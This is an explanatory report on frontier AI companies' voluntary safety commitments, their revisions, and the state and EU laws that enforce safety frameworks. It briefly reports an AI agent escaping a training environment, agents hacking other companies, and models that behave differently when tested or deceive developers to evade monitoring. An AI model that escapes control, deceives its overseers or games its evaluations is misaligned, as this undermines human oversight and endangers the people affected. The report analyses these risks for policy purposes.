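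More lawsuits alone may not be enough to make websites accessible. Retailers and makers of consumer goods faced 849 of the 1,202 suits in the 2024 recap, yet shopping sites averaged 71 errors in WebAIM's next scan, the most of any category. This suggests that the threat of a suit has not been strong enough to offset whatever makes shopping sites worse. It doesn't show that suing them is useless, because shopping sites have complicated pages and plaintiffs look for faulty ones.

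Follow-up may matter more than the number of cases. UsableNet's *Norway's HelsaMi Case* reports that the regulator found 119 errors on Norway's public health portal and set a deadline for repairs. When it checked again at the deadline, 64 errors remained, which led to the daily fines. Outsiders cannot make the same count after a confidential American settlement.

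## Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments and how companies have kept them

Norway's regulator could count the errors on a health portal because WCAG defines what an error is. The safety promises of AI companies are usually harder to check. Since 2023, developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models have made promises to the White House, at an international summit in Seoul, and in policies they wrote themselves. They have kept some of them, but OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their policies to take less careful rivals into account.

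### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish reports on what their models can do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

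Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke this text into 30 short excerpts to score each one. Some are easy to check, such as whether a company offers "bounties, contests, or prizes" to people who find flaws. The companies also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is harder to check because the wording doesn't specify how many staff that requires or whether the team must have the power to stop a launch.

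The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples, so on a literal reading a company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it. When the September group signed, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but the White House set up no procedure for checking whether they did.

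At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a further promise to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. Anyone could check whether a company had met the publication deadline. The promise about thresholds was weaker than it sounded, because each company chose its own and could revise them later. Carrefour, by contrast, did not write the accessibility test applied to it in court.

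### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues gave a company one point for an excerpt if the company's own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and no points otherwise. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and excerpt, citing a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team settled disagreements. They used only documents published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports.

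The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail companies published. Unlike WCAG's success criteria, many of these commitments were too vague to score as a clear yes or no.

| Signed | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
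| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The average score was 53 per cent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Membership may have raised their scores, since the forum publishes advice on keeping such commitments, but these companies also build the best-known models and have more to report.

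The average score is probably too high. Four of the 30 points were for labelling AI-generated sound and images, and companies whose models don't generate either could get all four without doing anything. A company that got those four points and scored 11 in total (37 per cent) would have earned only 7 of the other 26 (27 per cent).

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three each. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

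Companies averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is surprising because such rewards work only if people know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they already had a commercial reason to do.

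These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish reports, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Earning a point doesn't prove much either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also couldn't tell which practices the companies would have adopted without making a promise. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part and what they changed because of the commitment.

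### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy linked dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to block dangerous answers and protect the model's weights more carefully.

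The company also promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Its original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

The policy seems to have had some effect. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company turned on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, though Anthropic can't show that its policy was the reason.

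After the first year, Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It said that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be true, but H&R Block couldn't have relaxed its testing schedule, because a court had approved it.

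A smaller change in May 2025 is harder to defend. On 14 May, Anthropic revised the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Stopping a skilled employee from stealing a model is difficult, but Anthropic lowered the standard in the same month it had to start meeting it.

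The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- Its tests no longer gave clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
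- Governments had moved slowly, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's central argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. According to Firstpost, Anthropic gave Business Insider a similar explanation, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

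In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic can fairly reply that it had always called the policy a "living document" and had followed its own procedure for changing it.

The critics still have the better argument. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, most obviously by letting rivals get ahead. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. If it meant to pause only when they did too, it could have said so in the first version. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition forced it to.

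### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 contains two narrower promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

Under the first, Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Under the second, it will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can already make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

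Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to building a highly capable model, and one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic has promised to delay if it is clearly ahead or if everyone is careful, but neither condition holds here. Its promises therefore don't cover a close race with a reckless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous case. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but it didn't promise to do so.

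The new policy is also less precise about safeguards. Earlier versions listed required controls for some safety levels. Anthropic now finds such lists "overly rigid" for future models and wants developers to make a "strong argument" that risks are under control. It concedes that two developers may disagree about what makes a good argument. WCAG became more precise when it adopted a contrast ratio, but its working group could draw on research on eyesight. Nobody has a comparable formula for the risk that a model will help build a weapon.

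In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, about once a year, commission a review of whether it followed its own procedures. An outside expert must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately. If they justify going ahead largely by citing the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company, must approve the report.

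Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says "are not hard commitments". Some of them are easier to check than its commitments. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes that ran from April to September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but against a standard it had set in advance.

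Anthropic can change its policy fairly easily. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version and a list of changes by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. The National Federation of the Blind could sue when the US Justice Department delayed its web rule without first asking for comments, but Anthropic's policy gives outsiders no comparable right.

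Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026 and lists version 3.4 as current. Not every revision weakened the policy; one in April 2026 let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### OpenAI's framework and the missing reports

OpenAI made an allowance for rivals' behavior in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did. It revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe risks, to say that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and that it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

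OpenAI reasoned that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But the least careful company can then lower everyone's standards. If one developer releases a model that helps users hack into hospitals, a second may relax its own rules in response, and a third can cite both to justify doing the same. The duty to announce a change would let outsiders see this happening, but it wouldn't stop it.

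The framework had a serious test in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also cited early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework at the time and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs.

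Two weeks later, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A company that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches the top threshold will attract suspicion. But OpenAI applied the label when it could have avoided it by interpreting ambiguous tests in its own favour, and the extra monitoring was expensive. Whether OpenAI had enough people to run the framework is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

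Companies and critics have also argued about when a developer should publish a safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, which summarizes a model's tests and limits. It said the first version was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

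Google's excuse is weaker than OpenAI's, because users can run into a model's faults whether or not the developer calls it experimental, and a report is most useful before they start using the model. OpenAI's excuse is reasonable if the new model can't do anything more dangerous than models the company has already reported on. Without a report, though, outsiders have to take the company's word for that.

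### Checks from outside the companies

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outsiders check more of its work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors' role resembles that of the independent consultant in the H&R Block decree, except that H&R Block had to adopt the consultant's recommendations.

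Under the test in Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a company is accountable if outsiders can see what it does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. OpenAI's assessors help with the first condition and perhaps partly with the second, but none of the voluntary commitments meets the third.

Rost compares voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices, and considers the voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design. This is one analyst's judgement, but it is hard to dispute for promises that carry no penalty. He also points out that recent AI models can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so even full access may not reveal how a model normally acts. Accessibility inspectors don't have this problem, because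 an unlabelled button on a checkout page is still unlabelled during an inspection.

### A proposed limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to develop stronger protections against hacking. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary actions alongside principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

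The delay shows that a company may still hold back a model after giving up a general promise to do so. It may not have hurt Anthropic financially. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution.

The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on common limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each one, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

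Altman and Brockman want common rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports them as saying that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", when an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment in September. Anthropic described competition in much the same way when it dropped its promise to pause. A shared limit would address that problem directly, provided every serious competitor joined.

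The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token passage. Its average loss is (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) / 3, or 1.386, and its perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so companies limiting capability would agree not to go below a set perplexity.

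OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure of intelligence and published the company's own figures going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for such a measure. He quotes a commentator at METR who prefers it to a limit on computing power because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing.

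Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit that a complete system would have to address.

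Loss measures only that first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. As Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. A limit on loss alone would therefore give companies a reason to stop the first stage at the limit and put all their remaining computing power into the second. A model trained this way might become much better at hacking while its loss stayed the same.

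Companies might also be able to game this limit by making a model look less capable than it is. For example, a company could leave scientific papers out of the first stage of training, so that the model predicted them badly, and teach it the same science later. Companies would also have to agree on which text to measure perplexity on, since the same model will have a lower perplexity on simple news reports than on difficult mathematics.

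These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone. An AI company that reached a perplexity limit would have a strong incentive to make its models more capable by other means. WCAG's contrast ratio is also an imperfect measure, but a web designer who meets it has little reason to make the text harder to read in some other way. Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements, so he and Kaplan may not disagree much.

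The proposal has larger gaps than the choice of measure. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That description undervalues the figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published, which give competitors useful information about their progress, but it is accurate about the limits, because no company can exceed one until somebody sets a number.

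## Laws that make AI safety frameworks enforceable

OpenAI and Anthropic are still discussing how to measure a shared limit on AI capability, but some of their safety promises already have legal force. California has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Under these state laws, each company decides most of what it promises in its framework, but can be punished for breaking those promises or describing them inaccurately. The European Union also requires companies to reduce severe risks regardless of what they promise in their frameworks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

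### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, builds on the voluntary commitments. In its findings, the Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already published frameworks but concluded that some were not reporting enough to protect the public.

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a company could not escape through a small subsidiary, as Auchan did in France.

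Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

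California requires a company's framework to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside testers, the security of model weights, and models that the company uses only internally. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so a framework that promised to use outside testers "when the chief executive considers it useful" would arguably cover that topic. California has made binding whatever each company writes for itself, whereas the US Justice Department made one detailed standard, WCAG, binding on all local governments.

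A large developer must also publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A reporting delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be hard to justify. SB 53 exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but a company would struggle to use that exemption for a model open to the general public. A company also could not avoid the report simply by saying that its model is not a frontier model, as OpenAI said of GPT-4.1, because the legal definition depends on computing power.

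Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut this from $10 million, according to a State Assembly bill analysis.

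SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no penalty if it doesn't.

### Skipping a test, or deleting the promise first

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has promised in its framework to have an outside laboratory check whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The check takes three weeks, and a rival has just launched a stronger model, so the developer releases its own without the check.

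Because the company has failed to comply with its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company also reports that the laboratory did the work, the false statement could cost it another $1 million. But the company earns about $38 million a week. If the new model raises that by 10 per cent, waiting three weeks would cost about $11.5 million in revenue, far more than the two penalties combined. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so the attorney general might argue for a higher total if the company had skipped the check for several models.

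If the company deletes the promise before it releases the same unchecked model, it probably does not break the law, even though the public faces the same risk as before. It could adopt a new framework under which it will use outside laboratories "where appropriate", and release the model the next day. It would then have 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. Nobody has to approve the justification, so "Our competitors do not wait for these checks" would apparently be enough, provided it was true.

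The attorney general could still argue that the old framework remained binding until the company published the new one, so publishing before the release would be safer. The release report would also have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. And the framework must explain how the company revises it, so if the old version required the board to approve changes and the chief executive acted alone, the company would have violated its own revision process.

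Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The law would not have prevented this, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons for the change. The law may not even have covered the old promise, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Any company can divide its promises this way and keep the more ambitious ones in the voluntary document. The attorney general could argue that SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title, and that the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies to both documents.

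A good argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is that tests a legislature fixed in 2025 might already be out of date. But if a law punishes broken promises without requiring specific ones, cautious legal departments have a reason to promise less. Requiring a minimum set of tests, which an agency could update, would reduce that incentive.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

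A Californian developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
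- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first category is too narrow. If a criminal group copied a model's weights, this part of the law would not require a report until somebody was hurt, even though the group could misuse the model for years. The Assembly's analysis confirms that legislators deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

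Outsiders will learn little from the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. Large developers also send the office confidential assessments of the risks from internal models.

A blind customer discovers an unlabelled checkout button by trying to use it, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can know that it skipped a test, so employees may be the most useful source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would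 have dismissed her anyway. The court can also order the company to pay her legal fees.

The whistleblower suit is the only private lawsuit that SB 53 provides for. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from the protection. The new rights also don't cover disclosures to journalists. Employees in jobs that SB 53 doesn't cover have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

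### How New York and Illinois differ

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy much of SB 53 almost word for word.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
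| Threshold for main duties | More than 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Same, plus registration with the state | Same, plus registration and an annual independent audit |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
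| Who can sue over violations | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its most important addition is a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules, including further reporting and publication requirements, so New York can require more information without passing another law. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered.

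A large developer also can't build, release or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement identifying its owners and contacts. This requirement is closer to a permit than anything in accessibility law for ordinary websites is, but the state accepts the statement without judging whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Illinois passed its law by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the law's independent audit has no equivalent in the other two states, where a company only has to explain how it uses outside assessors.

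The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict the auditor's notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

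In the earlier example, an auditor would probably notice the missing laboratory check, so the company could no longer rely on outsiders not finding out. But the auditor would have less to object to if the company had first deleted its promise to do the check, because auditors assess whether a company "substantially complied" with the law, not whether its framework is adequate. A company whose framework promises little could therefore pass easily. Developers also choose their own auditors, so, like French retailers, they have an incentive to pick a lenient one.

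An audit can catch a company that skipped a test, but it can't solve the problem Rost raised about models that behave differently during tests, because the company's own records may then be misleading.

### The EU's duties and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

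The developer that deleted its promise of a laboratory check would be in a weaker position in the EU. The Act itself requires it to evaluate the model, so rewriting the framework would not remove that duty. The developer could argue that its other tests were good enough, and the Commission would have to assess that argument without a standard as exact as WCAG's contrast ratio.

A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in some of the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last requires signatories to write and follow a safety framework and to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. These requirements resemble SB 53's, except that the regulator can object that the framework itself is inadequate.

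Signing the code has some legal value. The AI Act lets providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The benefit is weaker than a presumption of conformity, but online shops waiting for the new EN 301 549 have had nothing similar.

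Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission says most relevant providers have signed. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the Act, so Meta still has to manage the same risks, though it doesn't have to use the code's methods.

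The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left this part largely intact. The changes postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule. While the amendments were being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had noted that the delay for high-risk systems would not directly affect those powers.

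### The Commission's first investigations

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. At €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so waiting three weeks for a test would usually cost less than such a fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, whereas SB 53 provides only for financial penalties.

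The Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a company's risk assessments with the company. It held these for a year before it could fine anyone, and it plans to use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market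 access*.

Euronews reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such incidents.

The Commission has a good argument that the Act covers an agent that escaped during training or internal testing, at least if the company also sells the model in the EU or plans to. The company could object that the Act regulates models on the EU market, but the Act also requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company might not even have to report a hack by such an agent if nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, unless the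 model had deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way.

The Commission may have a long time to finish these cases. Under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a total of ten years. If a company broke the Act in January 2027 and the Commission took one of these steps in January 2031, it could still fine the company in 2035.

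Staffing may limit enforcement more than time does. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of these models so far.

### American enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune reported that OpenAI had rated the model a "High" cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous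 and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a promise that a company drafted itself. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, vague drafting would have protected the company. If the court rejected it, the good-faith exception might not help OpenAI, because it applies to misleading statements and not to a failure to follow the framework. The Midas Project can't take the question to court under SB 53, and California's attorney general does not appear to have done so.

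The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an AI law because it already has the power to stop unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The subpoenas are demands for evidence and don't mean the agency has found any wrongdoing.

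The FTC's order against accessiBe, over its claims about automatic accessibility, suggests that the agency could also act against AI companies that make false claims about safety. If a company falsely told customers that outside experts test every model, the claim would be specific enough to disprove, whereas "We take safety seriously" would be much harder to challenge. An FTC order could also be more durable than a company's safety framework, because the company can't delete inconvenient terms from the order.

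Developers can also be liable for what they tell investors. US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to their decisions, and shareholders can sue for their losses. For example, a prospectus might say that a developer completes all its safety tests before release. If the share price falls when a newspaper reveals that the developer skipped three of them, investors who bought at the higher price could have a claim. In many cases, they would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts usually treat general expressions of commitment to safety as too vague to support a claim.

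This gives shareholders a right that SB 53 does not give the public, but it protects their money rather than other people's safety. All three state laws do not count a fall in share value as property damage, so even a $100 billion stock market loss would not by itself make an incident catastrophic.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a federal law to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress doesn't appear to have overridden the three frontier AI laws since then.

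Illinois enacted its law despite the administration's opposition. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

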